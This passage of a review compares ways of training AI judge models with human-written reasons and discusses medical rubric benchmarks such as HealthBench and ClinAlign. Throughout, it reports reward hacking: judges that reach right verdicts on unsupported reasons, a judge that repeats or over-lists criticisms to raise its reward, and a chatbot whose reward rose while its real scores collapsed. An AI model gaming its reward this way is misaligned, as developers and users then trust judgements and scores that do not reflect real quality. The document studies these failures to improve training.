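| Concerns only style, such as length or format | 3.8% | 26.2% |
| Cannot be verified from the two answers | 2.3% | 21.2% |

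GRPO's arithmetic predicts this entrenchment. The judge gradually stops checking, or at least stops writing about it. Developers who monitor only accuracy would miss the change, because accuracy would improve steadily.

In the judge trained on reasons, one-sided praise fell to 0.05 percent. Some of this drop comes from the method, because the splitting step keeps only faults. A reason that merely praises an answer therefore has little chance of a match, and training teaches the judge not to write it. The splitting step can't explain the rise from 18 to 62 percent in the other judge, because that judge was never rewarded for its reasons.

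The improvement in consistency also seems to depend heavily on the source of the human reasons. It was 0.12 on HelpSteer3-Atomic but only 0.014 on creative writing, where the annotators were different. Outside its training domain, the new reward helped mainly by preventing the loss of 0.07 that outcome-only training caused. The HelpSteer3-Atomic figure may be too high, since the paper describes the dataset as serving "both training and evaluation" and doesn't make clear whether the judge had trained on the test comparisons.

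### Valid reasons that the annotators left out

A judge gets no credit for a real fault that is missing from the human list. In the Valencia example, "novelists" and "Valcia" are real errors in answer B, but neither is on the human list. Where the judge placed them also lowered its rationale reward to 0.76. The reward would have been 1 if the judge had listed them fourth and fifth, after the three matching reasons. Training therefore teaches a judge to start with the faults that annotators tend to mention and to leave any others for the end.

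The judge with outcome-only training also pointed out both errors in this example. Its consistency was 0, and the paper describes its critiques as generic. Some of its other reasons are generic, such as praise for "proper markdown formatting", but its criticisms of the two errors are as specific as anything on the human list.

Sometimes an annotator does mention a point, but the splitting step removes it. In one comparison, a user claims that a "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted to being hypnotized by Margaret Thatcher. Douglas Hurd was one of Thatcher's ministers, and an annotator noted that his first name was Douglas. GPT-5 discarded this as extraneous when it compiled the list. GPT-5, which was also the judge, then criticized answer A for overlooking that the user probably meant Douglas Hurd, and this reason matched nothing on the list.

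Two careful people may also give different reasons for the same preference. Nvidia's team saw this in its own data. *HelpSteer3* explains that the team collected feedback from several annotators partly because people who give similar overall ratings may notice different problems. So a consistency of 0.4 is hard to interpret unless we know how well one annotator's reasons would match the others'. Wang, Liu and colleagues do not report such a baseline.

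Two examples in the paper show all three annotators' comments next to the final list, which gives a rough idea of how the annotators would score as judges. In a comparison about the television series *Continuum*, there are four faults on the list. The first annotator's comments contain two of them and the other two annotators' comments contain one each, so their scores would be 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, an average of 0.33. In the Thatcher comparison, a generous count gives 0.33, 0.67 and 0.33, an average of 0.44.

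These averages are close to the 0.4 that the best models reached, though two examples prove little. The paper prints some comments in shortened form, which lowers the annotators' scores, but each annotator is compared with a list that includes their own points, which raises those scores. It is quite possible that a typical annotator would do no better than GPT-5 or o3 on this test.

One of the paper's main conclusions is that language models can't yet replace people as a source of reasons, because even the strongest models score below 0.4. But if individual annotators also score around 0.4, the low figure reflects the variety of good reasons more than the models' shortcomings. The comparisons between models are more reliable. All the models are scored against the same incomplete lists, so omissions alone are unlikely to explain why o3 matches about twice as many human reasons as o3-mini.

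Researchers could build a proper baseline from the existing HelpSteer3 data by splitting each annotator's comments separately, then scoring one annotator's reasons against a list made from the other two. Because annotators may omit valid reasons, specialists could check a sample of the judge's unmatched reasons and label each valid, trivial or false. A reward could then penalize false reasons but not valid ones, whereas the current reward treats "Valcia" the same as an error the judge made up.

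## RM-NLHF and EnGRICH: spreading a few human critiques over many examples

Most preference datasets record only which answer was better, because written justifications cost much more to collect. The rationale-consistency method can therefore train only on collections that include them, such as HelpSteer3.

Two other methods try to make a limited supply of human critiques cover more examples. RM-NLHF (reward modeling from natural language human feedback), published by Wang and colleagues at Alibaba in January 2026, trains a second model to estimate how well a critique would match a human one. EnGRICH, published by Li and colleagues at Tsinghua University and Tencent in October 2026, trains a second model to write down the points a human critic would raise. In the main experiments, the human critiques all came from HelpSteer3 and covered 22 percent of RM-NLHF's 164,062 comparisons and 20 percent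 of EnGRICH's 60,000.

### How often correct verdicts come with unsupported critiques

Before training anything, Wang and colleagues had several judges compare answers from HelpSteer3's validation set. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro to measure how much the key arguments in each judge's critique overlapped with those in the human critique. Even when the verdict was correct, the critiques did not match in 26 percent of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44 percent for RM-R1, a reward model with 7 billion parameters. When the verdict was wrong, the critiques nearly always did not match either, so neither RM-NLHF nor EnGRICH gives credit for the critique in that case.

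These rates depend heavily on how they are measured. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also tested judges on HelpSteer3. It used Gemini 3 Pro to merge the annotators' comments into one reference critique and then to assess whether each judge had identified the decisive reasons.

| Judge | Mismatch among correct verdicts, RM-NLHF | Mismatch among correct verdicts, R-Align |
|---|---|---|
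| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.1% | 12.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 33.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | – | 12.5% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | – | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 5.6% |
| RM-R1 (7 billion parameters) | 44.2% | – |
| Qwen3-14B | – | 40.0% |
| RRM-32B | – | 59.0% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is twice as high in RM-NLHF as in R-Align. One likely reason is that RM-NLHF's measure penalizes a critique for extra arguments, while R-Align's checks only whether the decisive ones are there. Gemini 3 Pro's 5.6 percent is hard to trust because the model also wrote the reference critiques and compared its own critiques with them. On two collections without human comments, where it wrote the references from the labels alone, its rate was below 2 percent.

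Neither measure distinguishes an unsound critique from a sound one that raises a point the annotators left out. Weak judges clearly do often reach the right verdict without the human reasons, but the true rate could be quite low for the strongest judges.

### Scoring one critique against another

Wang and colleagues used their 49 labelled critiques to choose a reward. They tried three ways of telling sound critiques from unsound ones: asking a model directly, comparing the critique with every point in the human critique, and comparing only the core arguments, meaning those strong enough to justify the choice on their own.

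| Scoring model | Asked directly | Overlap with all points (F1) | Overlap with core arguments (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73% | 86% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 49% | 78% | 86% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 76% | 73% |

They chose GPT-5 mini with core arguments because it cost $2 per million tokens, compared with $15 for Gemini. It was right on 42 of 49 critiques (86 percent), so the reward is wrong on one critique in seven. With so few examples, the true error rate could be from about 7 to 27 percent.

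The reward is as follows, where w is a weight between 0 and 1:

reward = 1 + w if the verdict is correct and the core-argument F1 is above 0.5

reward = 1 if the verdict is correct and the F1 is 0.5 or lower

reward = 0 if the verdict is wrong, and −1 if the output has the wrong format

Because of the threshold, a judge can lose the bonus by adding true arguments. If the human critique contains a fatal error, such as a dangerous dose of metformin, that error is the only reference argument under the scoring instructions. A judge that names only the error has an F1 of 1. If it adds a second argument that it treats as decisive, precision falls to one half and F1 to 0.67, which still earns the bonus. If it adds a third, precision falls to one third and F1 to exactly 0.5, which does not.

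The penalty for extra arguments is meant to stop the judge from listing too many criticisms. When Wang and colleagues first rewarded recall alone, the judge learned to do this, and its benchmark scores fell. With F1, long training runs led it to repeat the same criticism over and over. Under the current scoring instructions, each critique is checked for repetition first and gets zero if it is repetitive.

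### MetaRM: a reward where no human critique exists

MetaRM, the second model in RM-NLHF, has the same architecture as the judge, except that its final layer outputs a number instead of text. It reads the request, both answers and the judge's critique. On comparisons with human critiques, it learns to predict the reward defined above. On comparisons with only a label, its prediction supplies the bonus:

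reward = 1 + max(0, prediction − 1) if the verdict is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Suppose w is 0.5. For a correct verdict, the judge gets a reward of 1.3 if MetaRM predicts 1.3, and a reward of 1 if MetaRM predicts 0.8. A well-formed answer still earns a reward only if its verdict matches the label.

MetaRM scores critiques without any human text for reference, so its task resembles the direct question that GPT-5 mini answered no better than chance. However, Wang and colleagues first train MetaRM for the task, using eight sampled critiques for each HelpSteer3 comparison. During reinforcement learning, the judge changes and its critiques become less like the ones MetaRM was trained on. At every step, therefore, the method scores new critiques against human ones, updates MetaRM on those scores, and then uses it on the remaining comparisons. A frozen MetaRM started out about as accurate as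 the updated one but became steadily less accurate.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues split HelpSteer3 in two and hid the human critiques for one half. Training with an updated MetaRM worked about as well as having human critiques for both halves. On seven benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter judge averaged 53.5 percent when only the half with human critiques carried a critique reward, 54.9 with a frozen MetaRM and 55.5 with an updated one. An 8-billion-parameter judge built on Llama scored 61.7, 62.7 and 63.6, respectively. The gains are modest, but the order was the same for both judges.

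### What RM-NLHF gained

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained judges with 7 and 32 billion parameters on the full 164,062 comparisons. They compared these judges with RM-R1 and RRM, two reward models that other teams had built from the same base models with outcome supervision.

| Judge | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| RM-R1 | 57.6% | 70.4% |
| RRM | 59.0% | 70.1% |
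| Outcome-only, same data as RM-NLHF | 61.6% | not reported |
| RM-NLHF | 63.4% | 73.0% |

The paper reports an average of 64.8 percent for the smaller RM-NLHF judge, but that covers only the first six benchmarks. The other rows average all seven, and on that basis the judge scores 63.4. Its gain over outcome supervision is therefore 1.9 points, not the 3.2 that the printed figures imply. The outcome-only judge was already 2.6 points ahead of RRM, so more than half of RM-NLHF's lead over RRM came from other differences, such as the training data.

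The corrected average also weakens two smaller findings. Giving credit for critiques that came with wrong verdicts lowered the score to 62.8 percent, which is 0.6 points below the corrected average, compared with 2 points below the printed one. Training MetaRM on the label-only data as well gave 63.3 percent, almost the same as without it.

The critiques changed more visibly. The outcome-only judge used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs on HelpSteer3's validation set, and the RM-NLHF judge used 4,436. Words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" became more common, while "comprehensive" and "clear" became rarer.

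The RM-NLHF judge's critiques were also more useful for repairing answers than the outcome-only judge's. Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro combine pairs of answers into one, changing only what a critique called for. With the RM-NLHF judge's critiques, 87.2 percent of the resulting programs passed a coding test, compared with 82.3 percent with the outcome-only judge's. Averaged over four language model judges, a chatbot trained with the RM-NLHF judge beat one trained with the outcome-only judge in 52 percent of comparisons and lost in 39 percent.

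### Key points instead of a single number

MetaRM gives a critique a score, which doesn't show what the critique got wrong. EnGRICH keeps that information by using lists of key points, each a checkable claim about one of the two answers. For the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, Qwen3.7-Max, a large Alibaba model, turns each critique into such a list. A smaller model, the key-point writer, learns to produce a list of one to five points from the request and the two answers alone, so it can also write lists for the 48,000 comparisons that have no critique.

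Another model, the verifier, compares the judge's critique with the list. It labels each point as matched if the critique covers it fully and correctly, missing if the critique omits all or part of it, and incorrect if the critique contradicts it. The table shows invented labels for the earlier pair of metformin answers, in which A advises against the drug and B recommends half a dose.

| Key point | Judge's critique | Label |
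|---|---|---|
| B recommends a drug that is unsafe at this eGFR | B's dose could harm the patient, because an eGFR of 24 is too low | Matched |
| A explains that the drug would build up in the blood | A correctly describes the build-up | Matched |
| A does not mention other treatments | A offers no alternative | Matched |
| B does not warn of lactic acidosis | – | Missing |
| A gives the correct cut-off, an eGFR of 30 | A's cut-off is wrong | Incorrect |

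The score, Keypoint-F1, combines two fractions:

precision = matched ÷ (matched + incorrect)

recall = matched ÷ all key points

Keypoint-F1 = 2 × matched ÷ (2 × matched + missing + 2 × incorrect)

Three points are matched, one is missing and one is incorrect, so precision is 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75 and recall is 3 ÷ 5 = 0.60. Keypoint-F1 is 6 ÷ (6 + 1 + 2) = 0.67. If the judge had omitted the cut-off, the score would have been 6 ÷ 8 = 0.75, so contradicting a key point lowers the score more than omitting it.

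This precision covers only statements about the listed points, so mentioning a fault outside them never lowers a judge's score, whether the fault is real or invented. RM-NLHF might penalize a judge for adding a real one.

A correct verdict earns 1 plus half the Keypoint-F1, or 1.33 in the example. A wrong one earns 0.

The key-point writer keeps learning while the judge trains. It produces several candidate lists for each comparison, and the verifier scores the judge's eight sampled critiques against each list. A list gets more reward the more clearly its scores place critiques with correct verdicts above those with wrong ones. For the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, it should also rank critiques with equally correct verdicts in the same order as the list from the human critique does. Only the preference label guides the reward for the other 48,000.

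### Revising a critique when every verdict is wrong

If all eight sampled verdicts are wrong, GRPO gets no training signal, so EnGRICH picks one of the failed attempts at random. It prompts the judge with the critique from that attempt, the key points and the verifier's labels, and the judge writes a new critique and verdict. The prompt does not reveal which answer is better or that the first verdict was wrong.

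If the new verdict is correct, the revised attempt replaces the old one. If it earns a reward of 1.33 and the seven other attempts earn 0, the group average is 0.17, so the revised attempt has an advantage of +1.17 and the others have −0.17. The training step treats the revision as if the judge had written it without the hints, so that the judge learns to do so. If the new verdict is also wrong, the group stays unchanged.

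The hints may still reveal which answer is better. For example, a judge given the key point "B recommends a drug that is unsafe at this eGFR" could change its verdict without assessing the evidence any better. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a correct verdict after revision does not prove that the critique improved. They also do not establish whether a revision succeeds more often than a ninth unguided attempt would.

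### The comparison on seven benchmarks

Li and colleagues trained two judges, one from Alibaba's Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode switched off and one from Google's Gemma3-12B. They also ran the earlier methods on both models. The table shows average scores over seven benchmarks, six of which Wang and colleagues also used.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.91 | 63.10 |
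| Imitating the human critiques | 61.41 | 65.20 |
| Outcome-only GRPO | 65.93 | 67.44 |
| Rationale-consistency reward | 65.86 | 66.60 |
| RM-NLHF | 66.25 | 67.21 |
| EnGRICH | 69.22 | 70.32 |

EnGRICH beat outcome-only training on all seven benchmarks with both models, a result unlikely to be due to chance. Training the smaller model to imitate human critiques made it perform worse than it did untrained. UniRRM-14B, the best public reward model that Li and colleagues tested, averaged 71.15, though its training data was different.

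Li and colleagues assessed the critiques with measures from the two earlier methods, using GPT-5.5 as the evaluator. EnGRICH had the best results on both. However, 28 percent of the smaller model's correct verdicts and 17 percent of the larger model's had critiques that failed to match the human core arguments. On comparisons that all the judges got right, the F1 between EnGRICH's critiques and the human points was only 18 to 19 percent.

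The judges then served as reward models for a small chatbot. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, the chatbot initially scored 84.8 percent. Its score fell to between 83.6 and 84.1 percent with the outcome-only, rationale-consistency and RM-NLHF judges, and rose to 87.1 percent with EnGRICH's.

### Why the earlier methods gained so little

The original papers reported clear gains from human critiques. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, those gains nearly vanish.

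| Method | Gain over outcome-only, original paper | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rationale consistency | +6.1 and +4.3 points (two models) | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| RM-NLHF | +1.9 points (corrected) | +0.3 | −0.2 |
| EnGRICH | – | +3.3 | +2.9 |

For rationale consistency, the amount of training data is probably the main reason. Wang, Liu and colleagues originally compared the two rewards on the same data. In the new comparison, the rationale-consistency judge could use only the 12,000 comparisons with human critiques, while the outcome-only judge used all 60,000. With one pass over the data in batches of 64, the first judge received about 190 updates and the second 937. On Qwen3-4B, the rationale-consistency judge still came within 0.1 points of the outcome-only judge with a fifth of the comparisons, which may even be evidence that the human reasons help. The study did not train an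 outcome-only judge on the same 12,000 comparisons, which would have shown whether the amount of data explains the result.

The benchmarks also differ. The largest gains from rationale consistency had been on JudgeBench, which Li and colleagues did not use. Both studies used RM-Bench, where the method originally gained 3.1 and 2.2 points over outcome-only training but lost 0.2 and 1.4 points in the new comparison.

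Neither explanation applies to RM-NLHF, which used all 60,000 comparisons. On the six benchmarks that the two studies share, its gain was 1.8 points in the original study and +0.3 and −0.2 points in the new one. The new study used a third as many human critiques and trained the judge on about 60,000 comparisons, while the original used roughly 300,000, counting repeats. The base models were different too. The original judges came from reasoning models that could write up to 8,192 tokens per comparison, and the new ones were limited to 2,048.

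The way advantages were calculated in the reinforcement learning may also have mattered. Both original methods divide each advantage by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO normally does, while Li and colleagues only subtract the group average. Suppose all eight verdicts in a group are correct and four of them earn a half-point bonus for the critique. The advantages are ±1 with the division and ±0.25 without it. In a group with four correct and four wrong verdicts and no bonuses, they are ±1 and ±0.5. Leaving out the division therefore halves the influence of the critique relative to the verdict. This also put EnGRICH at a disadvantage, but EnGRICH was designed around this setup.

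Li and colleagues offer another explanation, that the earlier methods reduce a rich critique to a single number. They chose the baselines and ran them themselves, with one learning rate for all the reinforcement learning methods. They left out Rubric-ARM, which learns its criteria from preference labels alone. Comparing EnGRICH with it could have shown how much of EnGRICH's gain depends on human critiques.

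### Where EnGRICH's gain comes from

Li and colleagues removed one component at a time. The averages below cover the same seven benchmarks, and the last two columns show how many correct verdicts had critiques that did not match.

| Version | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B | Mismatch, Qwen3-4B | Mismatch, Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 | 28.1% | 17.1% |
| No guided revision | 68.3 | 69.3 | 30.5% | 19.9% |
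| No Keypoint-F1 in the reward | 66.9 | 68.2 | 34.2% | 25.8% |
| Key points used only on the 12,000 critiqued comparisons | 67.2 | 67.4 | 32.7% | 22.1% |
| Key-point writer frozen after its initial training | 66.2 | 66.7 | 33.9% | 23.0% |

Guided revision adds about a point, more than half of it from one benchmark, RewardBench 2. Without guided revision, EnGRICH still scores about two points higher than RM-NLHF. Keypoint-F1 is also a single number, so the information lost by using a single number can't fully explain the gap.

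When the key-point writer is frozen after learning from 12,000 human critiques, the judge still gets both Keypoint-F1 and guided revision on all 60,000 comparisons. It scores about the same as with outcome-only training on Qwen3-4B (66.2 against 65.9) and worse on Gemma3-12B (66.7 against 67.4). Nearly all of the advantage over outcome-only training therefore depends on training the writer further. In four-fifths of the comparisons, only preference labels guide that further training, and they reward key points that predict the verdict, whether or not a human critic would have raised them.

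Wang and colleagues had earlier found that mixing critiqued data with label-only data, and rewarding critiques only on the critiqued examples, was worse than outcome-only training, which ignores critiques. EnGRICH's restricted version uses an equivalent setup, but it beat outcome-only training by 1.3 points on Qwen3-4B and matched it on Gemma3-12B.

Li and colleagues kept all 60,000 comparisons and labels but varied the number of human critiques, using 0, 3,000, 6,000 or 12,000. Benchmark accuracy, critique quality and the correctness of the key points all improved with more critiques, and some of the gains appeared with the smaller sets. The verifier hardly improved, so an untrained model might do that job.

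However, the condition without human critiques also left out the initial training of the key-point writer and the verifier. Part of its disadvantage may come from the writer starting with no training in writing key points, and initial training on machine-written lists would have been a fairer control. The smallest set that helped is also large for expert annotation, since MedThink-Bench has only 500 questions.

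### R-Align: letting a machine write the missing critiques

Lai and colleagues avoid the shortage by having Gemini 3 Pro write a reference critique for every training comparison. For HelpSteer3, Gemini merges the annotators' comments, and for the other collections, it receives the label and must justify it. They instruct it to fall back on tone or formatting if the answers do not differ in any important way, so a mislabelled comparison will still get a confident justification. During training, another model checks whether the judge's critique identifies the decisive reasons in the reference. The judge gets a reward of 1 if its verdict is correct and the reasons match, and 0 otherwise.

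As in the rationale-consistency experiments, outcome-only training made the reasons worse. On HelpSteer3, the mismatch rate of Qwen3-14B rose from 40.0 to 46.9 percent, while its accuracy rose from 74.1 to 75.5 percent. With R-Align, the mismatch rate fell to 29.2 percent and accuracy reached 76.3 percent. On the other benchmarks, R-Align's accuracy was mostly close to that of outcome-only training, although it was 3.9 points higher on RewardBench 2.

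The difference was clearer in the chatbots trained with these judges. They averaged 61.7 points over eight benchmarks with the R-Align judge, 59.4 with the outcome-only judge and 59.1 with the untrained one. An earlier pair of judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, had almost identical accuracy, but RRM-32B had a much higher mismatch rate. The chatbot trained with RRM-32B kept earning more reward while its benchmark scores collapsed.

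Lai and colleagues tried several judges as reward models for training chatbots. A chatbot's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with how often its judge reached the right verdict on HelpSteer3 for reasons that matched the human ones, but only 0.37 with the judge's accuracy. These correlations come from about seven judges, most of them versions of the same two Qwen models.

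## HealthBench and ClinAlign: physicians' reasons turned into scoring criteria

Physicians can also turn their reasons into a rubric, a list of criteria that each carry points. A judge then checks an answer against one criterion at a time instead of comparing two pieces of free text. OpenAI built HealthBench, its 2025 benchmark of health conversations, this way. *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used rubrics to train a medical model.

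### From a critique to a score

The physician's note on the metformin answer contains at least three checkable points. The weights below are invented. The original answer advises against metformin because it "damages the kidneys". The second answer is "No, but his doctor can suggest other drugs."

| Criterion | Points | Original answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against starting metformin | +8 | Met | Met |
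| Mentions that other treatments exist | +4 | Not met | Met |
| States that metformin damages the kidneys | −6 | Met | Not met |
| Points earned | | 2 | 12 |

HealthBench divides the points earned by the points available:

score = points earned ÷ sum of all positive points

The original answer scores 2 ÷ 12 = 0.17 and the second scores 1, although the second gives no reason. The rubric leaves out the threshold of 30 and the build-up of the drug in the blood. The physician could add a criterion for the build-up, but the judge would only check that the answer mentions it, not that the advice follows from it. The negative criterion covers only the one error the physician had seen, so an answer that blamed liver damage would lose no points.

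In return, a decisive point can count for more than a minor one, unlike in MedThink-Bench.

### HealthBench

HealthBench contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, nearly ten per conversation, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it. According to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation of an open-source version, for each criterion a judge reads the conversation and decides whether the answer meets that criterion. A single answer can score below zero, but the minimum average over all conversations is zero.

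Of the criteria, 39 percent concern completeness, 33 percent accuracy, and 16 percent context, such as asking for missing information. The rest concern communication and following instructions.

OpenAI checked the grader by comparing its decisions with those of physicians who had judged whether fixed answers met particular criteria. It measured agreement with macro F1 for the labels "met" and "not met", where random guessing scores about 0.5. The grader scored 0.709 and did better than the average physician in five of seven themes, according to figures cited in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models on Expert-Authored Clinical Reasoning* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026). So the grader applied the criteria about as well as a typical physician, but its score was far from perfect, and physicians evidently disagreed often about whether an answer met a criterion.

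Scores also vary between set-ups. Inspect Evals reran HealthBench on samples of 250 conversations, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. o3 scored 0.51, compared with 0.60 in OpenAI's paper. On HealthBench Hard, a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.21, compared with 0.02 in the paper. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the gaps are too large to come from sampling alone. The judge is the most likely cause, although model versions and settings may have contributed.

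Physicians who answered without AI scored 0.13. With the help of models from April 2025 they scored 0.48, and those models scored 0.49 on their own. Busy physicians tend to write short replies, and a rubric with so many completeness criteria favours long ones, so the low score is not good evidence that unaided physicians give bad advice.

HealthBench no longer separates the best models well. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes it as approaching a "noise ceiling" for them. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that compares medical benchmarks, dropped it because eight models of very different ability had such similar scores (a standard deviation of 4 points or less out of 100).

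### HealthBench Professional

HealthBench Professional (2026), OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, tests answers to clinicians, whereas the original mainly tested answers to patients. According to *MDIA* (Cruz and Rey-Blanco, 2026), OpenAI selected the 525 cases from 15,079 conversations that physicians in 50 countries had held with a model. The cases include consultations, documentation, research questions and deliberate attempts to provoke unsafe answers. Physicians wrote criteria for each case, and GPT-5.4 grades the answers.

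The score includes a correction for length, because a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion:

adjusted score = score − 1.47 × (length in characters − 2,000) ÷ 500

GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and the penalty for length lowers its score by 3.5 points, from 68.2 to 64.7. Longer answers still raise the score if every 500 extra characters add more than 1.47 points before the penalty.

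| Source of the answers | Published score | Before length adjustment | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 43.7 | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.8 | 57.2 | 3,818 |
| ChatGPT for Clinicians, at its release | 59.0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.5 | 64.1 | 3,228 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.7 | 68.2 | 3,185 |

The physicians had unlimited time and web access, as The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports.

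*InclusionMed* reports the benchmark scores of ten leading models from several companies by type of task. The median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculation. Safety and ethics had the widest range, from 21.0 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to 62.5 for GPT-6 Astra. The communication and calculation categories are small, so their medians are less certain.

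Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, took the first two places in all six medical specialties that *InclusionMed* lists separately, but came fourth and fifth across all five of its benchmarks. They may be better at this kind of conversation, but OpenAI also designed the benchmark and supplies the grader. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 model responses for the company, and their feedback becomes criteria that guide its work on health. Its models may therefore fit this style of rubric unusually well.

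A grader from another company would be a partial check. Cruz and Rey-Blanco of TietAI tested their own system, which runs on Google's Gemini models. It scored 62.7 with GPT-5.4 as the grader and 65.9 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. An earlier version scored 58.5 with a GPT-5 grader and 66.0 with Gemini. Gemini may give higher scores to text from its own model family, or it may give higher scores to all text. To distinguish these explanations, both graders would also have to score a system built on GPT.

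A simpler source of variation in the same paper is how much of the conversation the model receives. In 115 of the 525 cases, the clinician asks a follow-up question. Common evaluation software passes only the last message, so the model receives a request for "a table" without the topic. Passing the whole conversation raised the system's score by 5 to 6 points, more than GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol.

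### Good format, missing reasoning

A single score can hide which kinds of criteria a model fails. In July 2026, Ismail and colleagues published a small comparison of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all of which now have successors. Practising clinicians wrote five difficult cases, including a cardiac arrest during brain surgery and a ruptured aorta at a hospital without a vascular surgeon, and drafted an ideal answer to each. From these answers the team derived 184 criteria, with weights from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical). Experts then graded the models' answers.

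| Type of criterion | Number of criteria | Met, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 5 | 100% |
| Following instructions | 8 | 87.5% |
| Safety | 67 | 38.8–44.8% |
| Reasoning | 123 | 28.5–42.3% |

An answer can thus look like a competent clinical note but omit most of what matters. In one case, a patient with pre-eclampsia, a dangerous form of high blood pressure in pregnancy, also had severe asthma. The drug labetalol lowers blood pressure but can narrow the airways. All three models ruled it out, but the clinician wanted them to assess how severe the asthma was and then weigh the drug's benefit against that risk.

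The team kept only cases on which the three models averaged below 60 percent, so the percentages don't describe clinical work in general. The figures for format are based on only 13 criteria. All three models missed the same 55 of the 108 critical criteria, and 33 of those 55 come from the pre-eclampsia case. Without that case, the share that all three missed falls from 51 to 31 percent. A single wrong decision early in an answer may make it fail many criteria at once.

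Ismail and colleagues' central claim is that models meet trivial criteria and miss critical ones. This contrast depends on only 11 criteria with weights of 1 or 2, most of which the models met. Among the other 173, the models met about as many of the critical criteria (32 to 42 percent) as of those with weights of 3 (27 to 46 percent) or 4 (24 to 38 percent). The models did badly on clinical substance, but the data do not suggest that they did worse as its importance increased.

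### ClinAlign: from rubrics to principles

Lyu and colleagues used rubrics as training material. They started with 103,575 requests from HelpSteer3 and Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. GPT-5.1 identified 7,034 as medical. The original preferences came mostly from ordinary users, so three physicians chose the better answer in each pair. The physicians were unanimous in 55 percent of cases, so any two of them agreed about 70 percent of the time. They agreed with the original users in only 60 to 64 percent of cases.

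The physicians recorded which answer was better. GPT-5.1 then read the question, both answers and the majority preference, and wrote the first version of the reasons as 7 to 20 criteria. One physician corrected the draft and a second checked it, and they repeated this until both agreed. They accepted 75 percent of the rubrics in the first round, and none needed more than three rounds.

The whole effort took 632 hours of physicians' time and cost $15,173, or about five and a half minutes and $2.16 per rubric. Each review took only about two minutes, even if those hours exclude the time spent choosing the better answer. That is little time to read a question, two answers and up to 20 criteria and notice what is missing. A machine's draft can also anchor the reviewer's judgement.

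Rubrics for individual questions do not help with new questions, so Lyu and colleagues condensed them into 119 general principles. They categorized these by the urgency of the problem, the uncertainty of the information, the user's expertise and the type of task, such as medication safety or interpreting tests. Within each category, they grouped similar criteria, derived candidate principles and refined them with physicians. One principle for uncertain cases is to state the limits of remote advice and avoid a definite diagnosis or dose.

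GPT-5.1 then classified 16,872 further medical questions, retrieved an average of 23 principles for each, and turned these into criteria specific to the question. Much of the physicians' detailed knowledge is gone by this stage. A principle such as "check whether the patient's kidney function rules out the drug" would apply to the father's case, but it contains no threshold. GPT-5.1 has to supply the number 30 from its own knowledge, and no physician wrote a rubric for that question.

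A pilot experiment suggests why the researchers did not just train a model to imitate good answers. GPT-5.1 used the physicians' criteria to write three answers to each of 3,000 HealthBench questions, and a small Qwen model learned to reproduce them. The Qwen model's score rose from 41 to about 52 percent on those questions but showed no lasting improvement on 2,000 other HealthBench questions. Lyu and colleagues argue instead for reinforcement learning with rubrics, in which a model writes its own answers and earns more reward for those that meet more of the criteria.

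The same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 5.2 to 22.9 percent on HealthBench Hard after training on the 7,034 physician-reviewed examples. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with the full framework reached 33.4 percent. The principles can also help after training, when a tool retrieves those that fit a question and turns them into criteria that the model uses to revise its draft.

The gain for the small model is large, but the comparison with other models is hard to interpret. In a chart by OpenAI, o3 scored 31.6 percent on HealthBench Hard and GPT-5 with reasoning scored 46.2. GPT-6 Astra, a much newer model, scored 34.2 before length adjustment. It is unlikely to be worse than GPT-5 at difficult health questions, but its answers on this subset averaged 1,697 characters, and shorter answers score lower. Training on lists of criteria may teach a model to cover more points in longer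 answers, so a fair comparison of ClinAlign's result would also account for length.

### What clinicians prefer and what they consider safe

ClinAlign's criteria start from the answer that most physicians preferred. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such preferences favour safe answers. They analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians, who did not know which model had written each answer. The clinicians also rated answers from −2 to +2 on several criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy. A rating of −1 or −2 meant a clinically important failure.

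| Model | Preference rank among 12 | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 1 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 3 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

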